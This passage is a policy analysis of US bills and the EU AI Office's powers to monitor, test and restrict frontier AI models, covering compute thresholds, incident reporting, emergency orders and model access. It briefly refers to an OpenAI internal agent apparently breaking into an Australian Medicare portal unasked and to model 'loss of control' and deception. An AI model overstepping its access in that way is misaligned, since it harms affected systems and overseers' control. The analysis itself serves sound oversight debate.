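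In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues published a narrower framework, limited to the largest models and to extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They gave Congress four options for who would oversee these models: a coordinating body drawn from existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a new agency. Their bill that December, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. It lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

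Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to hand over code and model weights on request and take part in the tests, though not necessarily pass them. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Hawley told Raw Story, in *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, that "our bill", apparently this one, was "pretty modest". The same article reported that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was content to let AI companies police themselves.

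Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause the development of advanced AI until a federal agency existed to protect the public from it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. Some current models arguably do both already, so the bill's scope would depend heavily on whether a model had to meet all the criteria or only some.

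Licensing lets officials act before anyone is hurt, but to refuse a licence they need a standard that the model has failed. A company that lost its licence could reasonably challenge any passing score the officials chose, because test scores can't yet be converted into levels of risk.

### Writing the centre into law

Less ambitious bills would establish the US centre in law, so that a commerce secretary could not simply close it. The Future of AI Innovation Act passed the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024 but went no further. Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two other senators reintroduced it on 26 February 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would also set up prize competitions, require science agencies to publish at least 20 datasets, and order a review of federal rules that may hinder AI.

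Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), comes closest to the monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark proposed. It would allow the centre to measure the capabilities and limits of AI "over time". But companies would not have to share data with the centre, and the bill would give it no enforcement power. The bill would also bar all federal, state, local and tribal agencies from regulating a company using information it shared with the centre.

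This last clause might make developers more candid. However, if a tester found that a model could help make a pathogen, she could tell the developer, but no regulator could use her result against the company. Lieu's bill would authorise only $10 million, for 2027, and the section on the centre would expire after six years.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has made the most progress. He introduced it on 18 June with four colleagues from both parties, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Transformer expects that the centre would do much the same work as now, with more stability and a little more money. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but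 would not by itself stop the White House telling it to withhold its findings.

### Licensed auditors

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have moved the centre out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, and had it license private organisations to audit frontier developers. Developers would have had to hire an auditor but not to follow its advice. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre's proposed budget was $300 million over three years.

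Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into smaller bills. They put most of its safety provisions into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced on 23 July. This bill does not mention the centre and gives the licensing work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The design resembles the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. The government sets the goal that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, and licensed "independent verification organisations" work out how to assess this. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than a test written into law. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete, but would need staff who could recognise this, and the bill does not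 authorise any money for them. Its only source of funds is a fee that covers the cost of registering developers.

The most detailed proposals of 2025 and 2026 compare as follows.

| Proposal | Host | Models or companies covered | Access to information | Sanctions | Money for the body | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Code and weights on request | At least $1 million a day | – | Not passed |
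| American Leadership in AI Act | Commerce (NIST) | Companies that volunteer | Voluntary | None | $10 million for 2027 | Not passed |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Commerce (NIST), with a study of moving the centre | Companies that volunteer | By agreement, as now | – | $20 million a year | Approved in committee |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Commerce, outside NIST | Frontier developers | Through licensed auditors | – | $100 million a year | Split into smaller bills |
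| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, under a new Under Secretary | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger companies | Incident reports; licensed verifiers | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Registration fees | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |

### A dangerous model under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose a company has trained a model above the threshold, which is 10²⁶ operations according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The model is not on sale. In a test, staff discover that it can help people make a biological weapon, beyond the help they could find in public sources.

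The Under Secretary might not learn at once that a developer had found a dangerous ability in a test. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, but the term covers only stolen model weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by a model, and actual catastrophic harm. The discovery should instead appear in the summary of risks from internal use that large developers must submit every three months. If the company's verifier judged the danger to be imminent, the verifier would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce. The bill sets up a confidential channel through which an employee could report an incident, but it contains no protection against dismissal.

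The reporting duty might work better for events like the Medicare breach. The bill counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident, whereas California requires that it cause death or injury. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but if it covers an agent breaking into a system without being asked to, OpenAI's report to the Commerce Department would have been due by 15 August, almost four weeks before the company wrote to Australia.

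Once the Under Secretary knew about the model, she could order an extra assessment at any time if the company was in the top tier, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years. The verifier would have a right of access to the company's records, staff and systems, and the Under Secretary could read the verifier's full report. But the bill gives neither her nor the centre's testers a right to run the model themselves. A middle-tier company, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would need only a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework.

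The verifier can recommend changes to the model but cannot order the company to make them. The company has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. Refusing the advice does not by itself break the law, but the Attorney General can seek fines if the company withheld records or ignored its own framework. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

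Only the Secretary could stop the model, by issuing an emergency order against its development, release or internal use. The order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the bill, such as help with weapons. The bill defines an imminent risk as "present or impending". On a literal reading, an attack need not be close, because a model that is in use and could help a terrorist already presents a risk. Fathom seems to assume a stricter reading, and the courts would have to choose between them.

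If the company fought the order and both sides used all the time allowed, it would run like this:

- **Day 0:** the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. The company first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
- **Day 10:** the company applies for a hearing.
- **Day 40:** the Secretary rules on the application.
- **Day 45:** the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one.
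- **Day 135:** a final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it on the basis of a new finding.

A company could not challenge a provisional order in court until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but the hearing officer could be someone the Secretary picked. Anyone who deliberately defied the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

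The power would not cover every dangerous model. A model that could break into poorly defended government portals would qualify only if the likely damage was enormous. An order binds the developer and those working with it, so it probably would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded an open-weight model. The Under Secretary could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so she could not adjust it as algorithms improved.

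The emergency order would become the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would have barred the June 2026 export controls on Mythos and Fable if the administration had justified them by such a risk. But officials could still restrict a model by citing another reason, such as keeping the technology from foreign rivals.

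### Why the bills stalled

The biggest obstacle has been pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House still asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". As a compromise, the June draft would have displaced state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats objected to the pre-emption and Republicans to the regulation. Transformer concluded that the pre-emption clause had "all but killed" the draft's chances in that Congress.

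The FRONTIER Act limits pre-emption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, which Trahan's office names as the targets of pre-emption. The clause has no end date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told a panel that even three years would be too long, calling it "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

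On the same panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that differing state rules cost companies money and hurt smaller businesses most. His group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in the use of AI. The point about small businesses has some force against state AI laws in general but much less against laws on frontier models, since few small businesses can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

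The timing of the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is harder to defend. The bill would pre-empt state laws as soon as it took effect, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready, which Congress could do by adding one sentence.

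There was a smaller dispute over funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that, at the committee meeting in June, Obernolte called $20 million a year for the centre "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew his amendment. He said nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer's sources gave another reason: a House rule stops bills from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the centre. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. An authorisation only permits spending, and the centre gets nothing until Congress appropriates the money.

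The draft also covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. Its authors therefore split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By then, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, considered the window to act before the November elections "essentially shut". Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

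### Commerce, Energy or a new agency

Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the centre to the departments of Energy, War or State. The AI Security and Innovation Act would postpone the decision by ordering a study, which would examine only whether to move the centre elsewhere within the Department of Commerce.

The Commerce Department already has the testers, their agreements with developers, and the officials who run export controls. NIST has tested companies' products for years without regulating them, which makes it easier for developers to be frank. The main objection to putting the body there is that the department exists to promote economic growth and might hesitate to hold back a profitable model. The FRONTIER Act would do little about this, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could overrule that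 official on emergency orders.

The Energy Department is well suited to testing for dangers that involve weapons. It has supercomputers, secure laboratories and staff with long experience of nuclear secrets that a commercial tester could never see. But it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving the centre there would not remove every conflict of interest. The War Department could advise the centre on military uses and the State Department could advise it on diplomacy, but the War Department would make a poor neutral tester because it buys AI models and has fought publicly with Anthropic.

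A new agency could have safety as its only purpose, and Congress could give its leaders fixed terms. A fixed term might have protected Collin Burns, whom the White House removed days after his selection. However, the courts may limit how far Congress can restrict a president's power to dismiss officials. The agency would also take years to build and would compete with the centre for the few experts available. Creating one makes more sense if Congress wants to license models than if it only wants to learn about them.

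There is also a reasonable case for creating no new body. The FTC can already demand answers from companies, the president can revive reporting under the Defense Production Act, and states are passing laws faster than Congress. Congress could also make companies liable for harm their agents cause, which would not require inspectors. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have proposed letting victims of hacking by AI agents sue the operators and developers, and Trahan has a similar bill. The threat of damages would give companies a reason to watch their own agents closely, regardless of what a regulator knew. But victims can sue only after the harm, and only if they find out whose agent was responsible. Australia, for example, could not have sued anyone over the Medicare breach before OpenAI sent its email.

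Commerce seems the best choice for monitoring over the next few years, mainly because the people who can test models already work there. It would be sensible to keep these testers separate from whoever issues licences and emergency orders, as the FRONTIER Act does, but to give them the right of access that the bill reserves for private verifiers.

### After the November 2026 elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They would need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic by which a minority can block a bill in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats are well short of that in both chambers, so Trump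 can still block a new AI law. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Trahan has begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she released a summary of a version with "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

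According to the same report, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The changes may help the bill in the House, where Democrats disliked the original clause. But they will probably make it harder to win over four Republican senators and persuade Trump to sign, because the White House wanted a national standard to displace stricter state laws.

Other members plan bills that would give the power to different departments. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a system that caused certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models. It is unclear which committee would handle such bills. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders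 lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions.

Congress can learn a good deal without passing a law. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the new committee chairs can hold hearings, demand documents, issue subpoenas and influence agencies' budgets. Democrats have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A subpoena could compel answers even from a developer that had not signed an agreement with the centre, though committees rarely have staff who can judge a technical answer. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI malfunctions, relying on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies.

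## The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, settled several questions that the US Congress was still debating at the end of 2026. It requires developers of large models to report to a public body, the EU AI Office, and gives the European Commission a legal right of access to the models. Developers have had to follow the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so there is still little enforcement to judge.

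### A place inside the Commission

The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. The Commission set it up on 24 January 2024, before the EU had formally adopted the Act, so that preparations could begin early. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office within the Commission's digital policy department, DG CONNECT, and makes it follow that department's yearly management plan. The department had to staff the Office with its own officials, and an existing EU programme for digital technology covers the running costs.

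Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reports that the office opened on 29 May 2024 under Lucilla Sioli, until then the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. Two of the five original units supervise companies. According to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, the regulation and compliance unit handles investigations and penalties, while the AI safety unit identifies systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm) and ways to reduce them. The other three work on robotics, innovation policy and socially useful applications. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists a sixth unit, for health and the life sciences.

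The Office has little formal independence because it is not a separate agency and the Commission as a whole holds the power to fine companies. The 2024 decision also asks the Office to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI and to support European competitiveness, so the Office has the same mixture of aims that critics dislike in the US Commerce Department.

In July 2026 the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another digital law, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Being part of the Commission evidently does not stop officials from punishing a large American company. It could still slow them down, because the commissioners who would approve a fine against an American developer also deal with Washington over trade and access to models.

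### What the 10²⁵ threshold does

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets basic rules for all general-purpose models and stricter rules for those with systemic risk. The Commission may presume that a model falls under the stricter rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer must then notify the Commission. RGPD's *Article 52 Procedure*, an online copy of the text, gives the deadline as two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Consider the training run described earlier, in which 20,000 chips perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 52 days. It would cross the threshold at this point:

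52 days × (1 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 14 days

Even a developer that noticed only then would have to notify the Commission by about day 28, more than three weeks before the run ended. In practice, developers calculate the total in advance, so the two weeks for notification could begin, and even end, before training starts. The Office can therefore learn about a very large model long before there is anything to test.

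Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer may contest by arguing that its model poses no such risk. The Commission may also designate a model that its developer has not reported, even one below the threshold, on other grounds such as its capabilities or number of users. It can change the threshold as algorithms improve. Under the FRONTIER Act in Congress, by contrast, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

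This flexibility answers much of the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger, but it requires technical judgment. Any official can check whether a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but someone has to discover that a small model is unusually good at cyberattacks before it can be designated.

### Documents and the Code of Practice

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

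The Act leaves the details of these duties open, but companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* mentions the Code's demands for multi-factor authentication and a ban on staff sharing accounts, both meant to prevent theft of the models.

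The safety chapter adds two regular sources of information, one of which is the model report. In it, the company describes the model, the risks it looked for, its test results and safeguards, and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The Office normally gets this report by the time the model goes on the market, which leaves little time to influence the release.

The other source is incident reports. The Code turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods that start when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement:

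- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- **10 days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

If the Medicare portal had been in an EU country and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Australia. The report would have gone to the AI Office, which works on AI full-time. But the agent was internal, and the AI Act does not clearly cover models that a company uses only internally.

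Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, and the Office can demand the same documents and access from it as from a signatory. Supervising Meta takes more work, because officials must first decide whether the company's own way of managing risk is good enough. With a signatory, they can check whether each promised report has arrived and contains what it should. Signing may also reduce a company's fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets one.

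The Office can also get information from sources other than model developers. Under the European Union's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024), companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer. The Commission has also opened a complaints tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

### From a question to a fine

The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission request any documentation a developer must keep under the AI Act, plus any other information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. Before making a request, the Office may talk to the developer in what the Act calls a structured dialogue.

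Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the Office can evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

Detailed rules on access came into force on 10 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand access to a model's weights and source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests, which helps keep the test questions out of the next model's training data.

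On paper, the EU AI Office has far more access to models than UK AISI gets. With the weights, the Office's testers could train a model further to find out what it can really do, which UK AISI often cannot.

If a test raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also order the developer to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The developer can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

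All this could take months, so the 2026 regulation adds an emergency power. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. Unlike the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act, this power depends on an apparent breach of the rules, so it would be hard to use against a company that had followed them all and still produced something dangerous.

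Fines come last. According to *Article 101* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the limit is:

*maximum fine* = 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California can impose at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can fine a company for intentionally or negligently refusing access to a model or giving a misleading answer, even if nobody was harmed.

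A company facing a possible fine has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. It can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the offence to impose a fine, which is reasonable for a legal case, but most frontier models are obsolete well before then.

### The scientific panel

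A panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" if its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs under the stricter rules. The Office can then investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf, and the Commission can appoint panel members as testers.

The alerts could be useful because the panel's members do not work under the Commission's management. A university researcher has less reason than an official to hesitate over starting an awkward case during trade talks, and the Commission would find a formal alert harder to ignore than a press article. But the Commission can still choose not to act, and the panel has no right of its own to examine a model. Its members must rely on public evidence and their own research unless the Commission obtains information for them.

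The panel has 60 members. Just before enforcement began, The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the panel had held its first meeting. Developers had by then been subject to the rules for almost a year.

### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, sending requests for information to AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the earlier date is more likely.

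There were two sets of questions.

| Subject | Recipients | What the Commission asked |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Some developers of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name | How they protect models against physical, human and AI-related threats; what independent evaluations they have had; how they monitor models after release |
| Training data and copyright | More than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks | The missing summary, and how they comply with EU copyright rules |

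The larger set of requests went to companies that had failed to publish a required document and had not been talking to the Office. These requests have little to do with dangerous abilities, and the companies can resolve them mainly by writing the document. The safety questions are closer to what a government needs to know about frontier development, but the Commission did not send them to every developer. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

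The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which caused some confusion about whether companies had to reply. When the Office supervises certain AI products, it can send either a formal decision or a "simple" request that the company may ignore. But these requests concerned models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request about a model, so companies do seem to have been required to reply.

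Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the Office, found its approach very cooperative before August. He thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have their paperwork ready. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The Act protects business secrets, so outsiders may never be able to see the answers or judge their quality.

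### Models kept out of Europe

The most severe test of Europe's access to AI models began before the Commission had enforcement powers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws, and the Commission wanted to examine it. By May, OpenAI was offering access to its own new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no firm discussion of access, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*.

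Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its advanced model, a step that required American approval. StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială* reports, citing people close to the talks, that the US government had at first opposed giving the model to any foreign government. In June a US national security order led Anthropic to cut access to two of its models. Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

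ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that access came three months after the model's release to selected partners. The agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the latest version.

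ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than the AI Office, gained access to Mythos 5 through negotiation when the model was not on general sale. ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the Office, so its findings can reach the people who enforce the Act. Those findings will probably be limited to cybersecurity, and the agency is unlikely to discover whether Mythos 5 could help someone make a pathogen.

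Before 2 August, the Commission could not have ordered Anthropic to hand the model over. After that date, its power to do so depends on whether Anthropic had placed the model on the European market, because the Act applies to foreign companies only if they do business there. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so it was probably outside the Commission's powers. Mythos 5 is a harder case. If Anthropic had supplied it to a partner in the EU, the Commission could argue that this counted as placing it on the market.

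The AI Act may also fail to cover some models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the law exempts some purely internal uses, but not if the model has systemic risk. The law might therefore cover a frontier model that a developer used in its Paris office, but probably not one that never left the developer's computers in California. Agents running on the California model could still break into a European website.

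*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack in July from a company's blog post. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. But the model mainly responsible was an internal one, so even a more active Office might have had no clear right to a report. Giving it that right would require a change in the law.

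### Does the Office have the people to use its powers?

A common criticism of the Office is that it has strong legal powers but too few technically skilled staff to use them, so companies will send it documents that nobody there can properly check. Its early history partly supports this. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised the Office for having neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into its setup. UK AISI had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier developers in less time.

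The Office took much longer than that to fill the posts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported the first appointment in December 2025, about a year and a half after the Office opened. He wrote that Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer science professor, became lead scientific adviser only days before enforcement began. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* says he will support the assessment and testing of models.

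The Commission has responded to the criticism. When asked after the news about Mythos whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, Virkkunen said that more than 40 of the Office's roughly 140 staff worked on AI safety and that ENISA was helping, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She added that access to models would "become mandatory" where necessary from August 2026.

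Forty people is a respectable number for reading reports and asking good questions. Mulani and Whittlestone thought three could run a scheme for reporting large training runs. Headcount is a weaker guide to the Office's capacity for testing, because an official who can follow a developer's risk assessment may not know how to build a simulated network or get a model to perform at its best. The Office can hire outside experts for that, but its own staff still have to choose the tests and recognise a poor result.

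The Office's first known steps needed lawyers more than testers, which fits the criticism. But the paperwork is useful, because a developer that describes its security in writing, and risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover for misleading the Commission, has a strong reason to check that the description is true. If one of its models later escapes, investigators can compare what happened with what the company claimed. A shortage of testers does not explain why ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, since UK AISI did not get it either.

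When the Office evaluates a frontier model under Article 92, the results will be a better test of the criticism. If its testers find a danger that the developer's own report missed, that will show the Office can do more than collect documents. Some outside experts want it to begin such an evaluation soon. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". She wants the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

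### Pressure from Washington and the 2026 Omnibus

American pressure has affected Europe's access to models, but it has not changed the Act. In July, after the fine against Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Such a threat cannot remove the Commission's power to fine AI developers, but it may well make commissioners more reluctant to use it. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners wrote to urge the Commission's president to use the powers "with confidence and resolve".

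Dependence on American models also weakens the Commission's position, because officials may find it awkward to investigate a company while asking it for access to its models. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission's July action plan on AI and cybersecurity consisted mostly of recommendations, and that the Commission still relied on negotiated access to models such as Anthropic's.

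Only one of these pressures, the demand for simpler rules, led to new legislation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began.

| Subject | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of models (Article 92) | No change |
| Fines on developers of models (Article 101) | No change |
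| AI products that the Office supervises (Article 75) | Gave it a larger role |
| High-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment | Delayed the rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products |
| Systems that generate sexual images without consent or child abuse material | Banned them from December 2026 |

The delay drew most of the attention, but it concerns products supervised mainly by national authorities. It does not change the duties of companies that train frontier models.

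The change to Article 75 expanded the Office's supervisory role. Under the 2024 text, it could supervise an AI product if the same company had made both the product and the underlying model. It now has exclusive responsibility for such products and also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. There is a practical case for this, since national authorities have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight member states had given the Commission a contact for market supervision, which was due in August 2025. But supervising chatbots and search engines also requires technical staff, and the Office will have to draw them from the same people it needs to test frontier models.

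## Institutes in other countries and their joint testing

The European Commission waited months when it negotiated for access to American models, even with a large market and the threat of fines. Most other governments have smaller markets and no company that trains frontier models, but several have set up institutes to test AI.

| Country | Host | Legal basis | Announced funding | Who does the testing |
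|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | Government decision | – | The institute, including in joint tests |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | AI Basic Act | – | The institute, including in joint tests |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government decision | S$50 million for the centre that became the institute | The institute, which has led joint tests |
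| Canada | Federal innovation department | Government decision | C$50 million over five years | The institute and outside researchers it funds |
| Australia | Federal industry department | Government decision | About A$30 million over four years | The institute, with other public bodies |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Government decision | – | Mainly universities and other partners |
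| China | An association of existing institutions | None of its own | – | Members, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |

The Chinese association, founded in February 2025, represents the country's AI safety researchers abroad and has no power over companies. The government controls developers through a separate rule, which requires a company to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rule does not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so officials learn much more from it about products than about development.

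### South Korea's AI law

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis and tasks such as analysing risks and developing evaluation methods. The science minister holds the powers over companies.

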